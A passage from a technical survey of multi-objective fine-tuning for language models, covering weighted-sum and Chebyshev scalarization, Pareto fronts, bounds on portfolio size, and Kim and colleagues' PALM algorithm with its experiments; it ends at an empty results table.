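Even without jumps, equal steps in the weights don't give equal steps along the front. On the quarter circle, five evenly spaced weights put the policies at 0°, 18.4°, 45°, 71.6° and 90°. The widest intervals are on either side of the 45° policy, where the worst-served user is 13.3° from the nearest policy and loses 2.7 per cent. Five evenly spaced angles would cut the worst loss to 1.9 per cent, but the developer would have to train at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.29, 0.5, 0.71 and 1. A small change in the weights turns the weight vector twice as far near equal weights as near either end, so evenly spaced weights leave the policies too sparse in the middle.

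Unequal reward scales leave larger gaps. Suppose the helpfulness model scores from 0 to 10, the harmlessness model scores from 0 to 1, and the developer trains on the raw scores. The same five weights now produce policies at 0°, 1.9°, 5.7°, 16.7° and 90°. Four of the five are close to the helpfulness specialist, and a user halfway across the remaining gap loses 19.8 per cent on the original scale. Training the even compromise would require a weight of only 0.09 on helpfulness. In the three-response example, the same change of scale moves the range of weights that selects the cautious answer from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.06–0.13, so a grid in steps of a quarter, which finds that answer on the original scale, now misses it.

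Developers can reduce the problem by dividing each reward by its spread before choosing the grid of weights, but the spread depends on which responses they measure. Harmlessness scores vary little across responses to cooking questions and a lot across responses to risky requests, so the two sets would give different scales. Agnihotri and colleagues ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would even imply, and the answer depends partly on which set developers use.

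Evenly spaced weights waste training runs when rewards are correlated. Suppose a developer adds a third reward model, for politeness, that gives the same scores as the harmlessness model. A grid in steps of one tenth has 66 weightings for three objectives, but the result depends only on the helpfulness weight, so the 66 runs produce 11 different policies. Eleven of the runs put no weight on helpfulness, and only one puts all of it there. A user who weights the three objectives equally in effect gives harmlessness two thirds of the weight. Real reward models overlap less, but any overlap skews the grid towards the quality they share.

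### Which policies weighted sums can reach

The missing cautious answer at (0.45, 0.45) illustrates a standard objection to weighted sums. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) states that changing the weights finds only solutions on the convex part of a front, where it bulges outward. Whether this matters depends on whether policies can randomise. A policy that tosses a fair coin between the full answer and the refusal averages 0.5 on both objectives, which beats 0.45. If randomised policies are allowed, the cautious answer is no longer Pareto optimal, and the front is the straight line between the two specialists.

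Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds generally for problems with finitely many states and actions. The average rewards that randomised policies can achieve form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum. This contradicted researchers' belief, held for more than a decade, that the achievable set has an irregular shape and weighted sums must miss part of its front. Language models normally sample their responses, so in principle the result applies to them. It does not apply if the developer always serves the single most likely response, because weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when randomising isn't allowed, as Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*.

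A policy can be reachable in principle and still be hard to find. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has two states and two actions. From the first state, its four deterministic policies score (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (12.5, 2) and (10, 2.5). The first is best when the weight on the first objective is below 1/6, the second between 1/6 and 1/2, and the third above 1/2. No weights select the fourth, although none of the others dominates it. The first three policies are the corners of the front, and every other point on it is a random mixture of two neighbouring corners. Reaching these mixtures requires a weight of exactly 1/6 or 1/2. At either weight, all mixtures of the two tied corners have the same weighted sum, so training may end at any of them.

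This is less serious for a portfolio. Roijers and colleagues point out that if users can randomise between policies, a set of deterministic policies that includes an optimal one for every weighting is enough, since mixtures of them supply the rest of the front. The developer therefore only has to find the corners of the front. An even grid finds a corner if one of its weights falls within the range where that corner is optimal, but the range may be too narrow to contain one.

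To remedy this, Lu and colleagues add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its choices over several actions. A KL penalty is equivalent, up to a constant, when the reference model treats all responses as equally likely. They proved that the bonus turns the jumps into a continuous path, so a small change in the weights produces a small change in the scores. They built the bonus into CAPQL, the method to which Shianifar and colleagues later added replay, and tested it on four simulated robots with five random seeds each. CAPQL scored higher than earlier weighted-sum methods on all four robots, and its scores varied less between seeds. But all the test weights were within 22.5° of equal weights, so the experiment shows little about the ends of the front. On one robot, they tried four strengths of the bonus. Stronger bonuses made training faster and steadier, but the strongest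 lowered the final score.

### Limited models and imperfect training

The convexity result assumes that the developer can choose any randomised policy. A neural network of a given size can represent only some of them, and a single network of that size may be unable to reproduce the average of two good networks' behaviour.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a simple case, a linear network that makes several predictions through one shared layer. If the layer is wide enough, a single network can fit every task as well as possible, so there is no trade-off. If the layer is too narrow, improving one task can make another worse, and the achievable scores form several curved surfaces that intersect. A balanced solution may lie in the valley where these surfaces meet, and no weighted sum can select it there.

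For example, suppose three tasks have ideal predictions with pairwise correlations of −0.2, and the shared layer passes on only one number. The best balanced network captures 36 per cent of the variation in each task. A lopsided one captures 60 per cent in two of the tasks and nothing in the third. With equal weights, the lopsided network has the higher average, 40 per cent against 36, and for any other weights some lopsided network leads by at least as much. The balanced network is nevertheless Pareto optimal among single networks. Hu and colleagues suggest randomisation as the remedy. Choosing at random among the three lopsided networks captures 40 per cent of each task on average, but requires keeping all three.

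For this narrowest layer, they proved that the front stays on a single surface only if one can reverse the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, but not with three when every pair is negatively correlated, as in the example. The proofs cover linear prediction and don't establish how often large language models run into the problem.

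Weighted sums have done better in experiments with deeper networks. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) notes that changing the weights should be enough to explore the whole front when the problem is convex, and tests whether neural networks are an exception. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that in several such studies, well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat methods designed for conflicting tasks. But in their own experiments on a real dataset, the specialised methods did better at finding balanced solutions. Even when weighted sums match a specialised method, they may not cover the front, because both methods could miss the same region.

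Training can also fail to find the best policy for a given set of weights. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that two runs with different weights may end at similar local maxima, solutions that no small change improves, because the policies are trained separately. They offer this as a reason for training policies together, but their experiments compare whole methods and don't isolate this cause. When two policies are similar, a developer can't easily tell whether the front has a wide corner there or training stopped short of the best policy. Starting one run from the other's policy, or from a different random seed, would help distinguish the two explanations.

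### Chebyshev scalarization and its costs

Adding a policy that is not optimal under any weights cannot reduce the approximation gap, because the gap only compares weighted sums. But leaving such a policy out matters to people whose preferences are not a weighted sum. For example, a safety team might require a minimum harmlessness score, or prefer a model that is always cautious to one that refuses half the time at random.

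Chebyshev scalarization is the usual alternative. The developer first finds the best achievable score on each objective, Rᵢ*, and then chooses the policy that minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

max over i of wᵢ · (Rᵢ* − Rᵢ(π))

In the three-response example, both best scores are 1. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for both the full answer and the refusal, and 0.275 for the cautious answer at (0.45, 0.45). If the model must give the same response every time, the cautious answer now wins whenever the helpfulness weight is between 0.355 and 0.645. The original cautious answer at (0.6, 0.6) wins between 0.286 and 0.714, so the set of four evenly spaced weights that missed it before would now produce it.

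Qiu and colleagues show a second advantage of Chebyshev scalarization using a straight front, which consists of all random mixtures of two options that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Weighted sums select one of the two ends, except at equal weights, where every mixture ties. With Chebyshev scalarization, each weight selects a different mixture. At weight w, the first score is 0.2 + 0.6w, so even steps in the weight produce even steps along the front.

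That depends on the front being straight. On the quarter circle, five evenly spaced Chebyshev weights leave a worst loss of about 4 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for weighted sums. The shortfalls are measured in the units of each reward, so unequal reward scales distort this method too.

Chebyshev scalarization is also harder to train with. The largest shortfall can switch from one objective to another during training, which creates a kink that ordinary gradient methods handle badly. Qiu and colleagues avoid the kink by rewriting the problem so that training alternates between adjusting the main policy, adjusting the emphasis on each objective, and improving one auxiliary policy per objective to estimate its best score. Their guarantees cover only randomised policies in problems with finitely many states and actions. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement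 Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also builds a training method on Chebyshev scalarization.

The formula depends only on the largest shortfall, so improving another objective may not change its value, even when nothing else gets worse. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, one option scores (0.8, 0.2) and another scores (0.8, 0.7). The second is the better choice, but the first is still weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no option beats it on every objective at once. Chebyshev training can return such a policy. A smoothed version of the formula, which counts all the shortfalls but gives the largest ones the most influence, makes this easier to avoid.

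Agnihotri and colleagues instead use constraints, maximising one objective while keeping each of the others above a threshold. On their toy problems, this method came close to the known front, while policies trained by direct preference optimization, which learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, missed large parts of it. One of their baselines learned from labels generated by a single weighted sum, so part of its failure comes from using only one weighting rather than from weighted sums in general. Thresholds may be easier to explain to users than weights, but a developer still has to choose which ones to train for, and a threshold that no policy can meet yields no solution.

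### When the rewards themselves come from comparisons

All of this assumes that the developer has a separate reward for each objective. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be recovered when annotators only compare whole behaviours. Annotators may judge one of two behaviours better, or judge the two equal, or incomparable because each is better in a different way. The learner knows how many objectives there are but gets no separate judgement on any of them.

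Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model so that an "incomparable" label becomes more likely as the objectives disagree more about the pair. The same labels can result from strong disagreement, or from mild disagreement and an annotator who is very sensitive to conflict. The learner therefore has to assume a level of sensitivity. If it assumes too much, it underestimates the disagreement. Its estimate is c times the true value, where c is the true sensitivity divided by the assumed one.

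With two objectives, training on the learned rewards with weight w is then the same as training on the true rewards with weight

½ + c · (w − ½)

apart from a possible swap of the two objectives. Every policy recovered this way is optimal for some true weights, but if c is 0.5, the full range of learned weights covers true weights only from 0.25 to 0.75. On the quarter circle, a user who cares only about helpfulness would lose 5.1 per cent however many policies the developer trained. If c is 0.1, the true weights run from 0.45 to 0.55, and in the original three-response example every policy gives the cautious answer. Only when c is 1 do the learned weights cover the full range.

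With three objectives, the labels also allow the learned objectives to be rotated into blends of the true ones. Drago and colleagues can guarantee Pareto optimality only for weights fairly close to equal. For weights further from equal, a recovered policy may be worse than another on every objective at once, by up to a quarter of the widest objective's range if c is 1. If c is 0.5 or less, that shortfall disappears, but the policies cover a smaller part of the front. The guarantees become vacuous beyond three objectives. They also assume that the learner has matched the annotators' labelling probabilities exactly, which is impossible with a finite dataset. Having annotators judge each objective separately, as they did for helpfulness and harmlessness in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, avoids the ambiguity about which objective is which and how strongly they conflict.

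## How many policies a given accuracy requires

The number of policies a developer needs depends mostly on the shape of the front. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three cases for two objectives. When the objectives are aligned, one policy is best for every set of weights. When they conflict and the front is a straight line, the policies at its two ends are enough, because the weighted sum at any other point lies between the sums at the ends. When the front curves outward, as the quarter circle does, the developer also needs policies in between. With more objectives, these cases can occur together. For example, brevity and clarity might be nearly aligned while both conflict with completeness.

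The front in the three-response example consists of two straight pieces that meet at the cautious answer, (0.6, 0.6). With three policies, one for each response, no user loses anything. With a single policy that always gives the cautious answer, a user who cares about only one objective loses 40 per cent. With two policies, one that always refuses and one that always answers fully, the worst loss is 16.7 per cent, at equal weights. Randomising reduces the worst loss for two policies to 11.8 per cent. One policy refuses 71 per cent of requests and answers the rest cautiously, while the other answers 71 per cent fully and the rest cautiously.

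### Counting policies on the quarter circle

On the quarter circle, a policy loses 1 − cos θ for a user whose weight vector points θ degrees away from it. K policies have to cover 90° between them. The best arrangement divides the quarter circle into K equal bands and puts a policy in the middle of each, so nobody is more than 45°/K from the nearest policy:

worst gap = 1 − cos(45°/K)

The gap is 29.3 per cent for one policy, 7.6 for two, 3.4 for three and 1.2 for five. For small angles it is close to 0.31/K², so doubling the number of policies cuts it to about a quarter. Reducing the gap to 1 per cent or less requires six policies, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent or less requires eighteen.

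The best five policies lie at 9°, 27°, 45°, 63° and 81°, which correspond to helpfulness weights of 0.86, 0.66, 0.5, 0.34 and 0.14. None of them is a specialist. Five policies at evenly spaced weights, which include both specialists, leave a gap of 2.7 per cent, more than twice that of the best five.

*GRMR*, a paper on choosing a few representative items from a database, contains the formula for other two-dimensional fronts. If a user's weights point at angle ψ, replacing an item t with an item s costs

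1 − (|s|/|t|) · cos(θₛ − ψ)/cos(θₜ − ψ)

where |s| and |t| are the lengths of the score vectors and θₛ and θₜ are their angles, as *GRMR* (2020) shows. On the quarter circle the lengths are equal and the user's ideal policy lies at ψ itself, which leaves 1 − cos(θₛ − ψ).

### From one set of weights to its neighbours

Developers don't know the shape of the front before training, so Kim and colleagues look for a guarantee that holds for any front. They aim for an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio, in which no user loses more than ε · opt(w) + δ, where opt(w) is the best achievable value of J at that user's weights w. A developer can divide the tolerance between relative error (ε) and absolute error (δ), so the pair at 22.5° and 67.5° on the quarter circle is (0.076, 0)-approximate, (0, 0.076)-approximate and (0.05, 0.03)-approximate.

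The argument starts from the observation that a policy trained for one set of weights should also serve users with similar weights. Suppose a user has weights v, and the policy π_w is optimal for weights w that satisfy

|wᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε′vᵢ + δ′ for every objective i

Then π_w falls short of the user's best value by at most

2ε′ · opt(v) + 2(δ′R_max + ε′f_max)

Here R_max is the largest value, over all policies, of the sum of the absolute values of a policy's average scores on each objective, and f_max is the largest KL penalty of any policy.

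The proof first shows that moving the weights from v to w changes any policy's J by at most ξ = ε′(opt(v) + f_max) + δ′R_max. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the weights, so it cancels in the difference between the two values of J, and f_max enters only because the weighted reward can exceed J by the size of the penalty. The best policy for v therefore has a J of at least opt(v) − ξ at w, and so does π_w, the best policy for w. Moving the weights back to v lowers π_w's J by at most another ξ.

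The first step works only if every average score is non-negative, a condition that the lemma's statement omits. Suppose two policies score (1, −1) and (0.05, 0.05), and there is no KL penalty. At weights (0.55, 0.45) the first policy is best, with 0.10. At equal weights it scores 0, while the second scores 0.05. Each of the first weights differs from 0.5 by only 10 per cent, so the lemma bounds the loss at 20 per cent, but the actual loss is 100 per cent. This could arise on Kim and colleagues' HelpSteer task, where zero is the starting model's average and a policy that gets worse on one objective has a negative score. Adding a large enough constant to every score to make all the averages non-negative repairs the argument, but the percentages are then measured from the new zero.

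Taken literally, f_max can be very large. Suppose the reference model assigns probability one half to each token of a certain 200-token response. A policy that always gives this response has a divergence of 139 and, at β = 0.01, a penalty of 1.39, which is more than the whole range of a reward that runs from 0 to 1. But the proof needs only the penalties of policies that are optimal for some weights, and the penalty of such a policy never exceeds its gain in weighted reward over the reference model.

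### A grid that covers every user

The developer needs a finite list of weights that includes a close match for every user. An evenly spaced grid does this badly when a weight is near zero. With steps of 0.1, a user with weights (0.95, 0.05) may have to use the policy for (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. A grid that keeps every weight within a fixed percentage avoids this, but its steps must shrink as the weights do. Staying within 10 per cent of a weight of 0.01 requires a grid point within 0.001 of it, and no finite grid can keep to that percentage for weights all the way down to zero.

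Kim and colleagues combine the two types of grid. They list the values 0, α, α(1 + μ₀), α(1 + μ₀)² and so on up to 1. For each grid point, they set one weight to 1, take the others from this list, and then scale all the weights to sum to one. With α = 1/8 and μ₀ = 1, the list is 0, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. For two objectives this gives nine grid points, with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.11, 0.2, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.8, 0.89 and 1. The listed values are spaced proportionally down to α, and the next value below α is 0.

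For d objectives, every user then has a grid point whose weights differ from theirs by at most μ₀vᵢ + dα on each objective i. By the closeness lemma, training an optimal policy at every grid point would give a portfolio with relative error at most 2μ₀ and absolute error at most 2(dαR_max + μ₀f_max).

Kim and colleagues' algorithm, PALM, trains at only some of the grid points and then discards redundant policies, and both shortcuts use up some of the tolerance. With the grid built at μ₀ = μ/3 to leave room for them, the theorem guarantees

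ε ≤ 2μ

δ ≤ 3dαR_max + 2μf_max

number of policies ≤ d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/α))^(d−1)

The last line counts grid points. There are d ways to choose the objective with weight 1, and each of the other d − 1 weights comes from the list.

The theorem assumes a perfect policy oracle, a procedure that returns the best policy for any weights. In practice the oracle is usually a training run, which falls short of the best policy. Kim and colleagues show that this shortfall adds directly to ε. If every run comes within 5 per cent of the best achievable value, ε rises from 2μ to 2μ + 0.05.

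### Why the bound is so loose

With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the theorem allows about 557 policies for two objectives, 232,000 for three and 86 million for four. It guarantees a relative loss of at most 20 per cent, plus the absolute error. On the quarter circle, R_max is 1.41, so the absolute error is at most 0.085. Two well-placed policies easily meet this guarantee. A single policy at 45° narrowly misses it, losing 0.293 for a user who cares about only one objective, where the guarantee allows 0.285.

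About half of the 557 comes from a simplification in the proof, which replaces ln(1 + μ₀) with the smaller μ₀/2. The grid itself has 285 points. The closeness lemma accounts for much more of the excess. Its bound on the loss grows in proportion to the change in the weights, whereas the actual loss on a smooth front grows with the square of that change. For a user with equal weights and a policy trained at (0.55, 0.45), the bound is 20 per cent, but the loss on the quarter circle is 0.5 per cent. For the nine-point grid above, the guaranteed relative error is 200 per cent, which is too large to guarantee anything, but nine policies trained at those weights would have a worst loss of 1.3 per cent.

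The proof can't assume a smooth front, though. In the three-response example, a policy trained with a helpfulness weight just above 0.6 always answers in full. A user whose weight is 0.55 gets a value of 0.55 from that policy instead of the 0.6 that a cautious answer would give, so a small change in the weights causes a loss of 8.3 per cent.

Counting grid points also includes duplicates, since different grid points can yield the same policy. The three-response example yields only three policies however fine the grid is, except where two responses tie. The largest portfolios Kim and colleagues report for each of their four tasks have between three and six policies, far fewer than the bound.

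### Exact sets and approximate ones

A convex coverage set contains an exactly optimal policy for every choice of weights, and Kim and colleagues describe their portfolios as a relaxed version of one. Such a set needs only one policy for aligned objectives, two for a straight front and three for the three-response example, but it needs infinitely many for the quarter circle.

A finite exact set can still be much larger than anyone needs. Suppose a model can refuse, answer cautiously or answer fully on each of 1,000 prompts, and the best response to each prompt changes at two helpfulness weights. If all 2,000 of these weights differ, the exact set has 2,001 policies, and neighbouring policies differ on only one prompt. Helfrich, Ruzika and Thielen (2023), in *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, note that for some standard optimisation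 problems the exact set can grow exponentially with problem size.

Zhang and colleagues' theory makes the stronger assumption that mixtures of a few basis policies reproduce the optimal behaviour for any weights, including how often each action occurs in each situation. A portfolio only has to match the optimal policy's score, which is easier. In Zhang and colleagues' check on a simulated hopping robot, the average error was 0.443 with three basis policies and still 0.231 with 15.

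Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, for any ε there is a set with an approximation ratio of at most 1 + ε whose size grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A simple count shows why such a set can be small. If helpfulness and harmlessness scores all lie between 0.01 and 1, the harmlessness range can be covered by 49 bands, each with an upper end 1.1 times its lower end. Keeping the most helpful policy in each band gives a set in which every achievable policy has a counterpart that is at least as helpful and within a factor of 1.1 on harmlessness. With three objectives, the same method keeps at most 49², or 2,401, policies.

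This count has the same form as the size bound for PALM, a logarithm divided by a tolerance, all raised to the power d − 1, but it comes from dividing up the scores instead of the weights. This makes the policies harder to find because the developer has to solve constrained problems, such as finding the most helpful policy with harmlessness between 0.50 and 0.55. Helfrich and colleagues give the example of cutting a network in two at minimum cost. Fast exact algorithms exist for one kind of cost or a weighted sum of two. For two separate costs, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that no algorithm can efficiently build these approximate sets for every desired accuracy unless P = NP.

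Diakonikolas and Yannakakis therefore relaxed the requirement in 2008 to allow approximation by a mixture of several members of the set. Helfrich and colleagues prove that this relaxed requirement is equivalent to covering every set of weights. If scores are non-negative and there is no KL penalty, a portfolio has a multiplicative gap of at most ε exactly when, for every achievable policy, some mixture of the portfolio's policies comes within a factor 1/(1 − ε) of it on every objective. If no mixture came close enough to some policy, a line or plane would separate that policy from all the mixtures, and the direction perpendicular to it would give weights for which the portfolio has a gap above ε.

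The policies at 22.5° and 67.5° illustrate the equivalence. If a user with equal weights switches between them at random, the average is 0.653 on both objectives. This is 7.6 per cent below the ideal 0.707, the same as the portfolio's gap. Mixing also reduces the pair's approximation ratio from 1.85 to 1.08.

### How many policies any front could need

Database researchers have studied almost the same problem, with items in place of policies. *Efficient Processing of k-regret Minimization Queries with Theoretical Guarantees* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) defines the "maximum regret ratio" by the same formula as the multiplicative gap. In one example, there are nine basketball players with scores for points, rebounds and steals, and four users who weight these differently. If only Kevin Durant is selected, the user who mostly wants rebounds loses 37 per cent. Adding Dwight Howard reduces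 the worst loss to 16 per cent, for the user who mostly wants steals, and adding Dwyane Wade removes that loss as well.

Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets*, prove that a set whose size is proportional to 1/ε^((d−1)/2) is always enough, however many items the database contains, and state that this rate is the best possible in the worst case. They also quote an earlier bound by Nanongkai and colleagues, which grows faster but has no unknown constant. It says that r items can always bring the gap down to

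(d − 1) / ((r − d + 1)^(1/(d−1)) + d − 1)

For two objectives this is 1/r, so five policies are always enough for a gap of 20 per cent. For three objectives, 66 are enough.

A lower bound has to refer to a particular front, since aligned objectives never need more than one policy. For two objectives, the quarter circle gives such a bound. Each policy serves users within an angle of arccos(1 − ε) on either side, so covering 90° takes at least 45°/arccos(1 − ε) policies, or about 0.56/√ε. This agrees with the rate Agarwal and colleagues give.

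For three objectives, we can replace the quarter circle with an eighth of a sphere. The users whom one policy serves with a loss of at most ε lie in a circular cap of area 2πε, and the whole front has area π/2. One policy therefore covers at most a fraction 4ε of the front, so the portfolio needs at least 1/(4ε) policies. The true number is higher because caps can't cover a sphere without overlapping. When ε is below 29.3 per cent, the portfolio needs at least three policies, because no policy is close enough to serve two users who each care about only one objective, if those objectives differ.

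| Largest loss | Quarter circle | Enough for any front, two objectives | Eighth of a sphere | Enough for any front, three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 5 | at least 3 | 66 |
| 10% | 2 | 10 | at least 3 | 326 |
| 5% | 3 | 20 | at least 5 | 1,446 |
| 1% | 6 | 100 | at least 25 | 39,206 |

These totals are much lower than the 557 and 232,000 policies that Kim and colleagues' theorem allows for a relative loss of 20 per cent. But the theorem covers a harder problem. It includes a KL penalty, and its bound limits the number of training runs as well as the size of the portfolio. The database methods also start with a complete list of items and their scores, whereas a developer learns a policy's scores only by training it. Even with such a list, finding the smallest set can be hard. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete with three or more attributes when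 each user's choice is compared with their second-best item or a lower-ranked one.

### When each user cares about only a few objectives

All these bounds grow exponentially with the number of objectives, because the policies have to cover users who care about every objective at once. With ten objectives and the same settings as before, the bound in Kim and colleagues' theorem is about 10²³ policies. Each user may care about far fewer objectives, so Kim and colleagues also consider sparse preferences, in which each user puts weight on at most S of the d objectives.

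The developer can then build a separate grid for each group of S objectives and combine the results. Ten objectives with S = 2 give 45 pairs, so at 557 policies per pair the bound is about 25,000 policies. For a fixed S, the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of objectives, d. Kim and colleagues' corollary for sparse preferences allows a relative error of up to 12μ, which is 120% at μ = 0.1 and therefore no guarantee, but applying their main theorem to each group keeps the error at 2μ.

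Groups can also share policies. Suppose there are ten objectives and the front for every pair is a quarter circle. Two well-placed policies per pair would give a gap of 7.6 per cent with 90 policies. One specialist for each objective and one even compromise for each pair would give the same gap with 55 policies, because each specialist is used in nine pairs.

Most users will give some weight to objectives outside the chosen group. If that share of their weight is m and scores run from 0 to 1, moving it into the group changes any policy's value by at most m. The extra weight therefore adds at most 2m to the gap between the user's best policy and the best one in the portfolio. With 5 per cent of the weight outside the group, this limit is 0.1, about as large as the whole gap in many of the examples above.

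Correlated rewards can make a portfolio smaller too. If ten reward models effectively measure three qualities, any weighting of the ten is close to some weighting of three representative ones, so the developer needs to cover only the weightings of those three. The size of the portfolio depends on how many independent ways users' preferences can differ, which may be far fewer than the number of rewards.

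Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study a case where preferences differ in only one way, however many rewards there are. Each reward belongs to a different stakeholder, and the decision-maker has to choose how much to favour those who are worst off. A single parameter p controls this choice. At p = 1 the objective is the average reward, at p = 0 it is the geometric mean, and at p = −∞ it is the reward of the worst-off stakeholder. The number of policies needed to guarantee a fraction a of the best value for every p is at most proportional to

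ln κ / ln(1/a)

where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. The number of stakeholders does not appear in the formula. As p increases, the best achievable value can only rise, and over the whole range it rises by at most a factor of κ. The algorithm adds a policy only after the value has risen by a certain factor, which depends on a. For κ = 100 and a = 0.9, the expression is about 44, whether there are three stakeholders or three hundred.

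## Choosing which weights to train

A developer can choose the weights one run at a time instead of listing them all before training starts. The measured scores of the finished policies put an upper limit on how much a new policy could add at other weights. An adaptive method uses these limits to skip weights where the existing policies are already good enough and to train next where they may not be. PALM, the algorithm behind Kim and colleagues' bound on portfolio size, works this way.

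### PALM's lazy search

PALM starts with its grid of weights and no policies. For each set of weights v on the grid, it tracks two numbers. The realised value R(v) is the highest J that any policy trained so far achieves at v. Computing it requires no new training, because a policy's J at any weights is a weighted sum of its average scores minus its KL penalty. The second number, U(v), is an upper bound on the best achievable J at v. PALM uses a bound to avoid the training run needed to find the best achievable J itself.

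PALM counts v as covered when

R(v) ≥ (1 − μ₁) · U(v) − α₁

where the developer chooses the relative tolerance μ₁ and the absolute tolerance α₁. Among the weights that fail this test, PALM trains at the one that fails by the most. The new policy can raise R and lower U at many grid points, so PALM repeats the test everywhere and stops when every point passes. A run that finds the best policy for v makes R(v) and U(v) equal, so PALM never trains at the same weights twice.

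The upper bound can come from any of three certificates, and PALM uses the lowest value they give.

- **Distance.** The best achievable value changes slowly with the weights, so opt(v) ≤ opt(w) + R_max · max|wᵢ − vᵢ| for any trained weights w.
- **Convexity.** The best achievable value is a convex function of the weights, so a straight line between two trained points lies on or above it. If v = λ₁w⁽¹⁾ + … + λ_T w⁽ᵀ⁾, with non-negative λs that sum to one, then opt(v) ≤ λ₁opt(w⁽¹⁾) + … + λ_T opt(w⁽ᵀ⁾).
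- **Closeness.** The lemma about neighbouring weights, turned round, gives opt(v) ≤ [J(π_w; v) + 2(δ′R_max + ε′f_max)] / (1 − 2ε′) when ε′ is below one half.

Convexity needs only the values of finished runs, while the other two also need R_max, the largest total score any policy can reach. For HelpSteer, Kim and colleagues estimated R_max from 2,000 responses by the starting model, and a trained model may well exceed that estimate. The closeness certificate also requires non-negative average scores, an unstated condition of the lemma it relies on. Kim and colleagues used only convexity on their maths task.

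All three certificates rely on each run finding the best policy for its weights. An undertrained policy's low value lowers U as well as R, so the search can mark a region as covered when better training would have improved the results there.

### A search on the quarter circle

Suppose a developer has trained policies at the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) on the quarter circle. The best values at these weights are 1, 1 and 0.707. The table applies the convexity certificate to weights between the even compromise and the helpfulness specialist. The results for the other half of the range are symmetric.

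| Weight on helpfulness | Realised value | Upper bound | Certified loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.67 | 0.707 | 0.805 | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.828 | 14.6% | 7.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.883 | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| 0.89 | 0.889 | 0.935 | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |

The three runs therefore certify a loss of at most 14.6 per cent for every user, while the true worst loss is 7.6 per cent. The bound is loose because the runs cannot rule out a policy that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.414 for harmlessness. It would tie with the specialist at (1, 0), where harmlessness doesn't count, and with the compromise at equal weights, so neither run would have revealed it. In general, if two neighbouring policies on the quarter circle are an angle 2φ apart, the true worst loss between them is 1 − cos φ and the certified loss is 1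 − cos² φ, just under twice as much.

The other certificates give looser upper bounds here. At a helpfulness weight of 0.707, the best achievable value is 0.765, while the distance certificate gives a bound of 1.00 and the closeness certificate gives 1.29.

With a tolerance of 15 per cent, the search stops after these three runs. With 10 per cent and the nine-point grid from the previous section, the weights 0.33 and 0.67 fail the test, so PALM trains policies at those weights too. Every grid point then passes, so the search takes five runs instead of nine.

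### Pruning as a set-cover problem

The search can produce more policies than needed, because later policies can make earlier ones redundant. PALM therefore lists which grid points each policy covers, using tolerances μ₂ and α₂, and looks for a small group of policies that together cover the whole grid. This is the set-cover problem. Finding the smallest group is hard in general, so Kim and colleagues use the standard greedy method, which repeatedly picks the policy that covers the most remaining points.

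For the five policies on the quarter circle and a pruning tolerance of 10 per cent, the policy trained at 0.67 covers four grid points, from 0.5 to 0.89, and its mirror image also covers four. The greedy method starts with one of these two and ends up with four policies. The smallest cover has only three: the two specialists and the even compromise, each of which covers three points. The developer already had these three before the last two runs. Those runs produced no policy worth deploying, but they lowered the upper bounds enough to show that the original three met the tolerance on the grid.

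### Experiments with language models

Kim and colleagues tested PALM on four tasks. For maths problems (RLVR-GSM), they fine-tuned all the weights of a three-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 for brevity and helpfulness. For HelpSteer, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, on the same model using four reward dimensions. The other two tasks, Safety Alignment (helpfulness and safety) and Helpful Assistants (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), used MOD, a method that combines specialist models while they generate text. The next table gives the counts for the largest portfolio on each task, where a "policy call" is one training run or, for MOD, one setting of the mixture.

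| Task | Grid points | Policy calls | Final portfolio | Calls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 20% |
| Safety Alignment | 25 | 8 | 4 | 68% |
| Helpful Assistants | 61 | 14 | 6 | 77% |
| HelpSteer | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 99.92% |

The savings are largest on HelpSteer because its grid has 16 levels for each of four weights. Refining that grid from 1,105 points to 14,911 and tightening the search tolerances raised the number of calls only from 6 to 11 or 12. There was little to save on the maths task. Searches with relative tolerances of 1.25 to 5 per cent stopped after three to five runs, but most of the selected portfolios came from a search with zero tolerance, which trained at more than half of the 13 grid points.

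The baselines were portfolios of the same final size, trained at either evenly spaced or random weights. The worst multiplicative gaps over the test weights were as follows.

| Task | Policies | PALM | Even spacing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
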